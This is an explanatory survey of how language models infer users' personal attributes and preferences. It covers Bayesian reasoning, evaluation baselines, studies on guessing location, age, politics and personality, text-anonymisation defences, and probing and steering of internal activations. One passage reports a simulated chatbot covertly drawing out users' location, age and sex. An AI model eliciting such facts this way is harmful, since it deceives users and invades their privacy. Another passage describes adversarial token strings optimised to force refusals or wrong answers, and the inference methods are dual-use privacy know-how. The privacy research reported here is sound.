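# How language models infer facts and preferences about their users

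## What a model has to go on when it guesses about its user

A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many good replies depend on who is asking. Pension advice, for example, depends on the user's age and country. People often leave such details out, so the model has to guess. Researchers use the term attribute inference for guessing an unstated personal fact, such as age or home town. Preference inference means working out what someone wants or likes from their choices and remarks.

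Developers of assistants are interested in a model's ability to make guesses about its user, and privacy researchers worry about it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help draft an email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her health or her relationship with the manager, but a model can plausibly infer something about all three. Those inferences could help an assistant write a better email, but they could also be used by an advertiser.

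### Where the information sits

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, separates three kinds of memory that users tend to confuse. One is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so a chat on Monday doesn't change the model that answers on Tuesday, though a company may keep the chat and train a later model on it.

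A model can also use its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". The window holds the user's messages, the model's replies so far, the operator's instructions, and any documents or search results added by the surrounding software.

Lin's remaining category is storage outside the model, such as logs, profiles and databases. This material affects a reply only if the software copies some of it into the context window along with the user's question, which is how a chatbot can seem to remember its user. OpenAI, for instance, tells ChatGPT users that it may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones.

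When a model writes, it has only the context window and its parameters to go on. The parameters hold regularities about kinds of people. For example, someone who writes "colour" is probably not American, and someone who asks about nappy rash probably looks after a baby. The model can apply these regularities to anyone, including people who never appeared in its training text. The parameters also hold facts about named people, but the model can use these only if the training text mentioned the person and the context window contains their name or something equally identifying.

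Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give a similar split a mathematical form. Write X for the training data, Θ for the general process that produced it, and Θ̂ for the trained model. H(X | Θ) is the number of bits it takes to describe the data for someone who already has the general process. What the model has memorized is then

H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

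the bits that the trained model saves on top of that. Everything else it holds about the data counts as generalization. In transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure carries over to a model with 8 billion parameters, the model has room for about 3.6 gigabytes of specifics, and they cite a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes. Text compresses well, so the comparison is rough, but most of what such a model takes from its data has to be general. A person who turns up once in the corpus will usually leave little behind. A person whom thousands of pages describe is another matter.

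### Reading, inferring, recalling and looking up

A chatbot might treat a user as living in Porto for several reasons. The user may have written "I live in Porto", either in the current chat or in an earlier one that the software retrieved. The model may have used its knowledge of places to infer the city from messages in European Portuguese about steep streets and fog on the Douro. If the user gave a full name and the training text included a page about that person, the model may have recalled the city from its parameters. It may also have searched for the name with a tool and read the results after the software pasted them into the context window.

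These routes go wrong in different ways. A stated fact can be out of date or about someone else, such as the user's sister. Recall can confuse people who share a name or produce something plausible but false, and a search can return the wrong person's page. Unlike the others, inference will be wrong about some people even when nobody has made a mistake, as the arithmetic below shows.

A reply alone seldom shows whether the model recalled a fact from its parameters or read it in the context window, so experimenters control the input. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) first tests whether a model can recall an entity with no passage about it in the context window. The study also compared the activations of three models when they drew on a passage and when they drew on their parameters. The activations overlapped in the early layers and separated from the middle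 layers onward, which gives a probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) a difference to detect.

The line between reading and inferring is blurry, and some researchers draw finer distinctions than others. Monteiro and colleagues first extract what the user stated, then derive what the user did not state. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a scale on which a model rates each attribute it finds in a conversation, from 0.9 or above for "explicitly stated or very clear" down to 0.1 for something very speculative.

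Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, sort claims about a user into four classes. Grounded claims restate what the user revealed, and reasonable claims go one common-sense step further. Stereotype claims substitute a group tendency for evidence about the individual, and fabricated claims have no basis. Sun and colleagues gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims were stereotyped or fabricated. The share depended heavily on the task, ranging from 27% for the most concrete to 59% for the most imaginative. Describing an apartment from three facts about its owner's job and hobbies, for example, requires inventing details. Because the classes reflect whether the given facts support a claim, an unsupported claim counted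 against the model even if it happened to match the persona's hidden profile.

### Prior and evidence

The prior is what a model would guess about a user before seeing anything specific to that user. Evidence is anything in the context window that should change that guess.

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the prior. It gave 18 models 212 questions with no explicit demographic hints, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer the writer's gender, race, wealth, education and type of neighbourhood. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 almost always answered, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Across the models, the answers leaned heavily towards white, urban, well-off and highly educated writers, and in most models towards men.

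Panda and colleagues treat every such answer as overreach. But the prompt asked for a guess, so the near-100% rates don't show how often a model makes the assumption unasked. Questions that carry no evidence are also hard to find, since even an interest in cruises is at least a faint sign of money.

How much should a cue count? Take 1,000 users, of whom 30% belong to some group, say parents of young children. Suppose a certain turn of phrase is three times as common among the parents: 60% of them use it and 20% of everyone else does. Then 180 parents and 140 other users show the cue, and the chance that a user who shows it is a parent is 180 out of 320, or 56%. In odds, 3 to 7 times 3 gives 9 to 7. (This is Bayes's rule, and only the ratio of the two rates matters to it, not the rates themselves.)

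A model that guesses "parent" for everyone who uses the phrase is therefore wrong for 44% of them, but this is still the best guess available, because the opposite guess would be wrong for 56%. The prior matters as much as the cue. If parents were 5% of users, the same phrase would raise the chance only to 14%. A second cue of equal strength would raise the 56% to 79% if it were independent of the phrase, but cues often aren't independent. Someone who mentions a pushchair is already more likely to mention a pram, so the second mention adds less evidence than it would alone.

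Language models do something like this updating, but unevenly. In one test in *BayesBench* (2026), a model receives a new user's film ratings one at a time, with titles and genres disguised, and has to identify which of several types the user belongs to. Larger models assigned more and more probability to the true type as the ratings came in. In a related test, smaller models updated too little on the evidence, and larger ones could update too much when it was lopsided. *BayesBench* compares the models in the film test with a calculation that uses the exact probabilities behind the ratings. It treats this calculation as an upper bound because the calculation uses more information than the models have.

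### Two users, one input

A model uses the text in its context window to compute a probability for each possible next word or word-piece, and a sampling step picks one. If two users present exactly the same input, the model has the same distribution over replies for both. Their replies may differ because of random sampling, but the differences don't depend on who the users are. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) writes an assistant's behaviour as p(o | q, C), where o is the output, q is the request, and C is whatever information about the user the system has assembled for that request, so the user affects the output only through q and C.

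If the 320 people who used the telling phrase gave otherwise identical input, no rule for guessing which of them are parents could be right about more than 56% of them on average. That limit is the same for a small model from 2023 and any later model, so a better model can only get closer to it.

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves a general limit on what a model can infer from a prompt and illustrates it with pain. A patient's true severity is a number between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale, so severities of 0.41 and 0.49 are both reported as 5. If severities are spread evenly, the best estimate for anyone who reports 5 is 0.45, the middle of the interval, and the remaining error has a variance of 0.1²/12. Neither more training data nor a larger model reduces that error. A photograph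 of the inflammation might, because it adds information missing from the reported number.

Real conversations are hardly ever identical. Two people who each write a few hundred words will differ in spelling, rhythm and subject, and a stronger model may pick up differences that a weaker one misses, so capability still matters for long texts. But even a strong model can't tell users apart when they give it identical input, as can happen with short requests, ratings and multiple-choice answers. The same limit applies, less visibly, when two users' texts differ only in ways that have nothing to do with the fact in question.

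Group labels are a middle case, because a model gets the same input for everyone who shares a label. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of 1,000 real respondents. With no information about the respondent, the correlation between a model's answers and the respondent's own was between 0.34 and 0.60. Adding a demographic profile raised the correlation for five of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, which went from 0.58 to 0.61. The profile also drew the answers together. For 81% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the middle of the demographic group than the respondent's own were.

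Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping and compare it with a rate of about 50% for a randomly chosen member of the same group. Some of it follows from limited evidence, because the best single guess from a profile alone lies near the middle of the group, and real people are scattered around it. Limited evidence is a weaker explanation for their Qwen2.5-7B result, since profiles made that model's answers less accurate and still pulled 69% of respondents towards the centre. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, prove a related point about simulated survey respondents: under two stated assumptions, a fixed written profile cannot reproduce how a particular person's behaviour shifts between situations, however large the model is.

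More information about a person improves a model's guesses, though sometimes not by much. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), a model predicted whether a person would agree with a statement about religion. It scored 50.0% with no information about the person, 63.1% with demographics, and 65.7% with demographics and some of the person's other beliefs. For statements about politics, the scores were 50.1%, 57.5%, and 58.5%.

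The other remedy is to ask the user. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) treats a good answer as depending on both what the user stated and what they left implicit, and has the assistant either estimate the implicit part or ask about it. A user can answer "Do you have young children?" in a few seconds, and if the answer is honest, the assistant no longer has to rely on a guess that is 56% likely to be right.

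### What a test needs

A test of such guesses needs people whose true answers are on record. Otherwise it measures only whether the guesses sound plausible. It also needs a baseline, and random guessing is often too easy to beat. In the example above, a program that follows the cue is right for 74% of users, but one that ignores it and always answers "not a parent" is right for 70%.

*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post about GPT-3.5, shows how much the choice of comparison can change the meaning of a result. The model guessed facts about people from essays they had written for a dating site. It was right about gender 86% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 50%. On sexual orientation it scored 67%, well below the 93% that method would have scored.

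A stricter check is to remove the user's text and keep everything else. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked four older models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users would, with and without that user's posts. For the trait of openness, scored from 1 to 5, Google's small Gemma model was off by an average of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them. Both errors were smaller than the 0.68 for random draws from the general population, but the posts did not make Gemma's openness scores more accurate.

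Seeing the posts reduced GPT-4's average error from 0.58 to 0.50, but the error varied widely between users. It was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, roughly what one would expect from a model that rates nearly everyone as fairly open.

Some outputs have no single right answer to check against, such as a paragraph that may or may not assume the reader is a parent. For these, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's answers. They need to check the judge against people, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Sun and colleagues compared their judge with a human on 400 claims, and the two agreed on 89.8%. The four classes were about equally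 common, so chance alone would give about 25% agreement, and kappa comes to 0.86.

Not every judge does so well. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges over about 541,000 judgments. On pairs where one answer was objectively better, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 66% of the time, for a kappa of 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88. Repeating a judgment can't replace comparing it with people's judgments, because two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts on every run and still clearly favored answers based on their position in the pair.

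## Guessing age, place and politics from what people write

Few Reddit users state their age or income, so researchers testing a model's guesses need another way to get the true answers. For *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) inferred the answers by hand. They sampled 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and two authors spent a week reading them. For each profile, the two recorded what they could infer about eight attributes, how certain they were, and how hard each one was to infer. They could see which subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) the comments came from, and they could use a search engine for the hardest cases.

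The models received only the dated comments, with instructions to act as an expert investigator, reason step by step and give three guesses for each attribute. GPT-4, the best of nine models, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. These figures, and those in the table, cover only labels the readers were at least "quite certain" about.

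| Attribute | Writers with a label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Current location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within about five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income bracket | 40 | 62.5% |

Many of the income errors were near misses. GPT-4's first guess tended to be "low income" where the readers had chosen "no income", and the correct income label was among its top two guesses 87% of the time.

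Human readers took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Staab and colleagues therefore describe the model as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed figure compares total hours of human work with eight GPT-4 requests running in parallel, so the cost figure is the better guide to what has changed. Each profile costs about $4 with a human reader and 4 cents with GPT-4. A handful of such guesses can also lead to a person's name, since location, gender and date of birth together single out about half of the US population.

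### From a cue to a guess

In one example, a commenter complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 guessed Melbourne. In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the far left of the road, a manoeuvre that is common in central Melbourne and rare almost everywhere else. A cue that rare elsewhere can outweigh a very low prior probability. Suppose one commenter in 200 lives in Melbourne, and people there are 1,000 times as likely as others to mention hook turns when describing their commute. Such a mention then raises the probability that the commenter lives in Melbourne from 0.5% to about 83%.

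Guessing an age can take more steps. Another commenter remembers watching the 1969 moon landing with their father, and adds that it is their only memory from first grade. An American first-grader is about six, so the writer was born around 1963 and would be about 60 in 2023. In an easier version the writer gives their age at the time as six, which removes a step, and Staab and colleagues rate it 2 for difficulty instead of 3. (They invented these examples to resemble real comments, because publishing the real ones would have exposed the writers.)

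Comments from 2012 to 2016 could well have been in the models' training text, so a model might have recalled something about the writer. To check, Staab and colleagues gave most of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. Apart from a few well-known jokes, web addresses and similar common text, the models did not reproduce the comments. This rules out word-for-word recall, but the models could still have retained less exact information from the comments.

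A separate experiment with US census records suggests that GPT-4 didn't need to have seen these people before. Given a few facts about a person, such as job, age and area, it predicted their sex, income and place of birth almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 of those records.

### The task in notation

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, write the guesser's aim as a formula. Take a set D of pairs (u, t), where u is a person and t is text that the person wrote. There are k attributes, and yᵤⱼ is the true value of attribute j for person u. The guesser wraps the text in a prompt P(t), gives it to a model M, and gets back a guess ŷᵤⱼ for each attribute. The aim is to choose M and P so as to maximise

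E[ Σⱼ 1(ŷᵤⱼ = yᵤⱼ) ],

where 1(…) is 1 if the guess matches the truth and 0 if it doesn't, the sum runs over the k attributes, and E is the average over the people in D. In practice the guesser takes the model as it comes and changes only the prompt.

Under this formula, declining to answer scores the same as being wrong, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Staab and colleagues asked the model for three guesses every time. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instead uses a prompt that requires "Unknown" when the texts don't support an inference and rules out guessing from stereotypes. Accuracy figures from the two kinds of prompt aren't comparable.

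### Who supplies the true answers

The formula also assumes that somebody knows yᵤⱼ. With 520 people and eight attributes there are 4,160 true values, and Staab and colleagues had usable labels for 1,066 of them, about 26%. So the 85.5% is GPT-4's accuracy on facts that a careful reader had already worked out from the same comments. Its accuracy on the other 74%, which are presumably harder, is unknown. The researchers had also restricted the comments to 381 subreddits likely to reveal personal facts, and many of those subreddits were about a particular city or state.

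The labels could overstate a model's accuracy in another way. If the readers and GPT-4 both assumed that a commenter who talks about engines was a man, GPT-4 got credit even if the commenter wasn't. The labels could also understate a model's accuracy, because a correct guess based on a cue the readers missed would get no credit.

Staab and colleagues had both readers label about a quarter of the data. The readers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and on those GPT-4's first guess matched their label 92.7% of the time. But both readers could still have made the same mistake. The 51 labels that the readers could get only from subreddit names are a better test, because GPT-4 never saw those names and still got many of the labels from the text.

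Better evidence comes from a test that used labels from outside the study. PAN, a yearly competition in text forensics, had released tweets from accounts labelled by gender, split evenly between men and women. GPT-4 was right about 1,715 of 1,900 accounts, or 90%, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. The best specialised system in the 2018 competition had scored 82%, on a different set of accounts. GPT-4 scored about 8 points lower here than it did for sex on the Reddit profiles. Some of that gap may come from the readers' labels, and some from the difference between tweets and Reddit comments. The readers' labels may therefore have inflated GPT-4's Reddit score, but the PAN result shows that it can clearly guess gender.

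Researchers have tried other ways of getting labels at scale, and *SPARC* (2026) compares several. RedDust, a collection of more than 300,000 Reddit users, relies on patterns in which people disclose a fact about themselves, but people who announce their job online may differ from people who don't. SynthPAI consists of more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people, so an invented taxi driver's comments contain only the hints that a language model associates with taxi drivers.

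Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained very simple classifiers to predict Reddit users' self-declared traits from numerical summaries of single comments. Their results are a floor for what a language model should achieve. They measured performance in macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the classes. The average gain over always guessing the most common class was 0.25 for being female and for living in the US, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for the four Myers–Briggs personality dimensions. They had first searched for promising pairings of subreddit and trait, so these averages are on the high side, but the order, with personality last, is still informative.

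### Politics in talk about other things

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, also took their labels from outside the text. On Debate.org, a site for formal online debates, 3,511 users had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats in their profiles. For Reddit, the researchers chose 1,000 people whose comments had been well received in r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats, and excluded everything those people had written in the two forums. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B guessed each writer's party from one text at a time and gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

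A single text revealed little about its author. GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The best conventional classifiers reached 0.61 and 0.58, even though they were trained on the task.

Combining a person's texts helped much more, especially when confident guesses counted for more. Suppose GPT-4o labels two of someone's texts Republican, with confidence 5 and 4, and three Democrat, with confidence 1, 2 and 1. A majority vote gives Democrat. Weighting by confidence gives Republican, by 9 points to 4, and keeping only the most confident guess also gives Republican. Keeping only the most confident guess usually worked best. On Reddit, this rule raised GPT-4o's score on non-political forums from 0.61 for single texts to 0.80 for whole users, close to the 0.83 the model reached on political forums. On Debate.org the gain was smaller,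 from 0.62 to 0.69.

Such rules can only work if the model guesses better when it reports higher confidence, as GPT-4o did here. It was near chance on the texts where it reported the lowest confidence and above 0.8 on those where it reported the highest.

Debates about religion were nearly as revealing as debates about politics (0.74 against 0.75), and science and health scored about 0.7. Sports, music, fashion and films were less revealing. Some of the "non-political" texts covered political issues, such as abortion under health and the minimum wage under economics. But both models still did well after Lee and colleagues used classifiers to remove texts with political content. GPT-4o was more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. "Abortion" was among the most useful words even though both sides used it about equally, so GPT-4o didn't depend only on words that one party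 uses more.

Everyone in this study had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum. The study included no independents or people with mixed views, so its scores don't measure the errors a model would make if it had to assign them to one of two parties.

### Personality

Personality has no public record, so researchers measure it with questionnaires. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* The participants also took a standard test of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019, to sort people into three levels of each trait.

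RoBERTa's best accuracy was 61%, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026). It did best on agreeableness and emotional stability and poorly on conscientiousness, and longer histories improved its accuracy. For extraversion, chats about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline, or to about 48% if the baseline was one in three. These results show that chat histories contain some information about personality, but not that ChatGPT detects it, since RoBERTa was trained on the scores of hundreds of people.

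Without such training, models have done poorly. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models had to predict how each person had answered a ten-item questionnaire in the same session. The highest correlation was 0.27, for the item "tends to be lazy", where the guesses accounted for about 7% of the variation between people. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly below 0.10.

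Still, when Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same interviews, it gave almost the same trait scores each time. As with LLM judges, this consistency is not evidence of accuracy.

Even which traits are easiest to infer varies between studies. Conscientiousness was the hardest trait in the ChatGPT histories and the easiest in the interviews, where it was the only trait for which any model's correlation passed 0.15. Accuracy may depend more on the text a model reads than on the trait it is inferring. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot reached an average correlation of 0.44 when it was told to draw out relevant information, so a model that can ask questions may do much better than one that reads a fixed transcript.

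Staab and colleagues simulated a version of this in which a chatbot made friendly conversation while trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. It got 59% of these details right over 224 conversations. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal the information, so the figure is at best a hint of what would happen with people.

Some of the gap between a model's guess and a person's questionnaire answers could be the person's own error. In another study of AI personality ratings, people rated themselves, and nobody compared the AI's ratings with judgments by their friends or family, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*.

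The scores are much lower for personality, where people supplied their own labels, than for the attributes that Staab and colleagues labelled by reading. The objection about labels could explain this gap, but a simpler explanation is that personality may be harder to read than age or sex. A clean test would score the same guesses against both a reader's label and the writer's own answer.

### What ChatGPT tells its own users

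In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) had 15 Japanese adults who had paid for ChatGPT for more than six months ask it directly for information about themselves. Each gave GPT-5.2 a prompt listing 18 items, from name and age to values and an overall profile. For each item, the model had to separate what the user had stated from what it inferred, rate its confidence in the inference from 1 to 6, and answer "Not applicable" if it couldn't determine the answer. The users then scored the answers from 1 to 6.

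Users gave a 5 or 6 to 72% of the inferences made by the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering. The share was 80% to 90% for languages, interests and the overall profile, but only 45% for family composition. Some of the stated "facts" were doubtful too, since only three of the six about where a user came from got a 5 or 6.

GPT-5.2 declined to infer place of origin for seven of the 15 users, gender for six and age for five, but it never declined to infer personality or values. If the aim is to avoid unfounded claims, it should have been more cautious about personality than about those facts, because interviews and questionnaires suggest that personality is what models have the least evidence about. Users know where they grew up, but their ratings can't establish how accurate the profiles of their character were, because people can easily agree with a vague and flattering description.

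The model's confidence correlated with the users' scores at 0.41. Its confidence was rarely high when scores were low, but varied widely when scores were middling. The link was clearer in Lee and colleagues' study, which had independent labels and thousands of texts. In both studies, more confident guesses were more likely to be right, but a stated confidence of "5 out of 6" does not mean that a guess has a five-in-six chance of being right.

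### Can writers see it coming?

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans to predict what a model could infer from short comments in SynthPAI. Each comment revealed one of the eight attributes on Staab and colleagues' list, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight. Their ratings picked out the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. How often they used chatbots made no detectable difference.

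Participants then learned which attribute the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT when given the same information and a simple prompt.

Hiding these facts is hard because a rewritten comment can still contain clues. One comment read, in part, "folks respected me driving them around more", and a model inferred that the writer drove a taxi. A participant changed this to say that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", which kept the clue. ChatGPT removed the driving altogether, which prevented the inference. ChatGPT did worse with a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace. It wrote "a famous palace" but left in the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant made it a local ghost story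 about an executed man, which was vague enough to hide the city.

Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and the least successful. Among the rewrites examined closely, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for making the text more general and 71% for making it ambiguous. This sample was chosen to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the percentages are useful only for comparing strategies.

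People may soon have to watch what AI assistants write for them, as well as what they write themselves. In *InferPriv* (2026), an assistant with stored notes about a user drafts a reply on the user's behalf, and GPT-5.6-Luna guesses the user's attributes from the reply alone. If the reply asks for a low-sodium meal, the model has to name the attribute behind the request rather than repeat the request.

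### Cleaning the text

Ordinary privacy tools look for details such as names, addresses and dates. Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to blank out every place, person, organisation, date, age and number it detected in their dataset of Reddit comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with its detected place names removed. The tool helped most where the writer had almost stated the fact. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels and from 69% to 62% on the hardest, though the second drop is a difference of one guess because there were only 13 such labels.

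Wang and colleagues tested Rescriber, a newer tool that edits comments using either placeholders or more general wording. Among the comments where it found anything to change, placeholders stopped the inference in 24% and more general wording in 12%. In one comment, it changed "my wife" to "a family member". ChatGPT reasoned that someone who takes travel photos with family is probably of an age to be married, and guessed correctly.

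Yan and colleagues' method, TRACE, uses a language model to do the rewriting. A small model first finds the words that most influence a guess. Another model then guesses the attribute and explains its reasoning, and the rewriter uses the words and the explanation to change the text, after which the cycle repeats. On SynthPAI, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 34% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 35%. An earlier method, which also edits in response to a model's guesses, reduced accuracy to 42% and 44%, respectively. On another synthetic dataset, accuracy was roughly 25% with either method. Newer, stronger models may find clues that these missed.

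The effect varied by attribute. When Llama 2 13B did the guessing, TRACE cut its accuracy from 74% to 7% on location, but only from 79% to 53% on gender. The gender result may be close to the best any rewriting can do, since random guessing between two options is right about half the time, though Yan and colleagues treat it as a weakness of rewriting. Income is a clearer failure, with accuracy falling only from 51% to 41%.

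For open models, Yan and colleagues add a defence that leaves the text unchanged and appends a string of tokens that makes the model refuse to answer. A program finds the string by repeatedly swapping a few tokens at random and keeping each change that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "I". It then does the same for a second word, such as "cannot" or "apologize". This defence alone brought accuracy below 7% on four open models, and combining it with TRACE brought accuracy below 5%. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the success rate is 13% to 18%.

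The search requires the model's word probabilities, so the paper doesn't apply it to GPT-4o or Gemini. The added string protects only against an attacker who pastes in the whole text, because the original words are unchanged and anyone who notices the odd string at the end can delete it.

Qwen 2.5, a model that follows instructions closely, often refused to guess but then guessed anyway. One defence for such models is to search for a string that makes the model give a particular wrong answer, such as "male" when the writer is a woman. Combined with TRACE, this reduced Qwen's accuracy from 58% to about 5%. But if an attribute has only two values, an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the answer.

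## Looking for the user model inside the network

In most of the tests so far, someone asked a model to guess facts about the user. A chatbot helping with a cover letter gets no such request, but it may still assume that the writer is a young man and tailor its advice to him. The reply might show few signs of this assumption, so some researchers look for it in the numbers the network computes while producing the reply. They use the term "user model" for a representation of the user that shapes the replies.

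This work needs access to a model's internals, so most of it uses open models such as Meta's Llama, usually in the smaller versions.

### Reading a direction and adding one

A language model splits a conversation into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer of the network. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B has 2,880 activations per token at each layer. Training determines what they represent, and nobody labels them, so a researcher who wants to know whether they represent the user's gender has to test for it.

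The usual test is a linear probe. The researcher collects conversations labelled with the user's gender, runs each one through the model, and records the activations h at one layer, often for the last token, because by then the model has read everything. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a list of weights w and a constant b that make

p(woman) = σ(w · h + b)

high for the women's conversations and low for the men's. The term w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change. Conversations held back from the training show how accurate the probe is, and the researcher repeats the process at other layers to find the best one. The label can be anything that attaches to a text, including a traveller's taste in flights.

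If a toy network has only two activations, with h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.3) and b = −0.2, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Since σ(1.1) is 0.75, the probe gives a 75% chance that the user is a woman.

The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. Steering means adding a multiple of some direction v to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αv

With v = w and α = −4, the activations (2, −1) become (−1.2, −2.2), and the probe's estimate drops from 75% to 14%. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's weights always lowers its estimate, so the test is whether the reply changes too. If later layers use this direction to produce the reply, the reply should now suit a man; otherwise it should stay much the same. Steering can therefore provide evidence about whether the direction affects the reply, which a probe alone can't do.

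### The dashboard study

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues applied both techniques to Llama-2-Chat-13B and added a dashboard next to the chat window that showed users the probes' estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change an estimate, which steered the model and altered its replies. People who tried the system liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies and gave them a greater sense of control.

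The probes needed thousands of labelled conversations. Garg (2026) explains in *How High Is 0.6?* that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated them by playing users with a given attribute, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The study used two sets of probes. Reading probes used the activations after an added prompt that asked the model about the user, and they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Control probes, which supplied the directions for steering, used the activations at the end of the user's own message and were right 91% to 96% of the time.

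### How much the text gives away

These accuracies are impressive only if the attributes are hard to guess from the conversations by simpler means. Garg tested this without a language model, by training ordinary classifiers to predict the same labels using only weighted counts of the words, word pairs and short runs of characters in each conversation. The classifiers' accuracy serves as the baseline.

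| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Word and character counts (the floor) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All four reading probes scored within the margin of error of the floor, and all four control probes slightly below it. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can't establish that the model represents its users.

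Garg also proposes a general way to read a probe's score, as a share of the room between the floor and a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the reading probe scored 0.94 and the floor was 0.92. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling here and set it to 1, so U = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25 (Garg gets 0.27 from unrounded figures). The probe seems to have captured about a quarter of what the word counts missed. But the margin of error on the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U falls from 0.45 to 0 across that range. For education, U is negative. When the floor is this high, the formula mostly magnifies noise, so Garg recommends comparing the raw scores instead.

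The formula is more useful where the text reveals less. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of Llama 2. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe for the smallest version of the model scored 0.88, while predictions from the spelling of the place names alone scored 0.61. The probe closed about 70% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect score, an improvement that is hard to explain by spelling.

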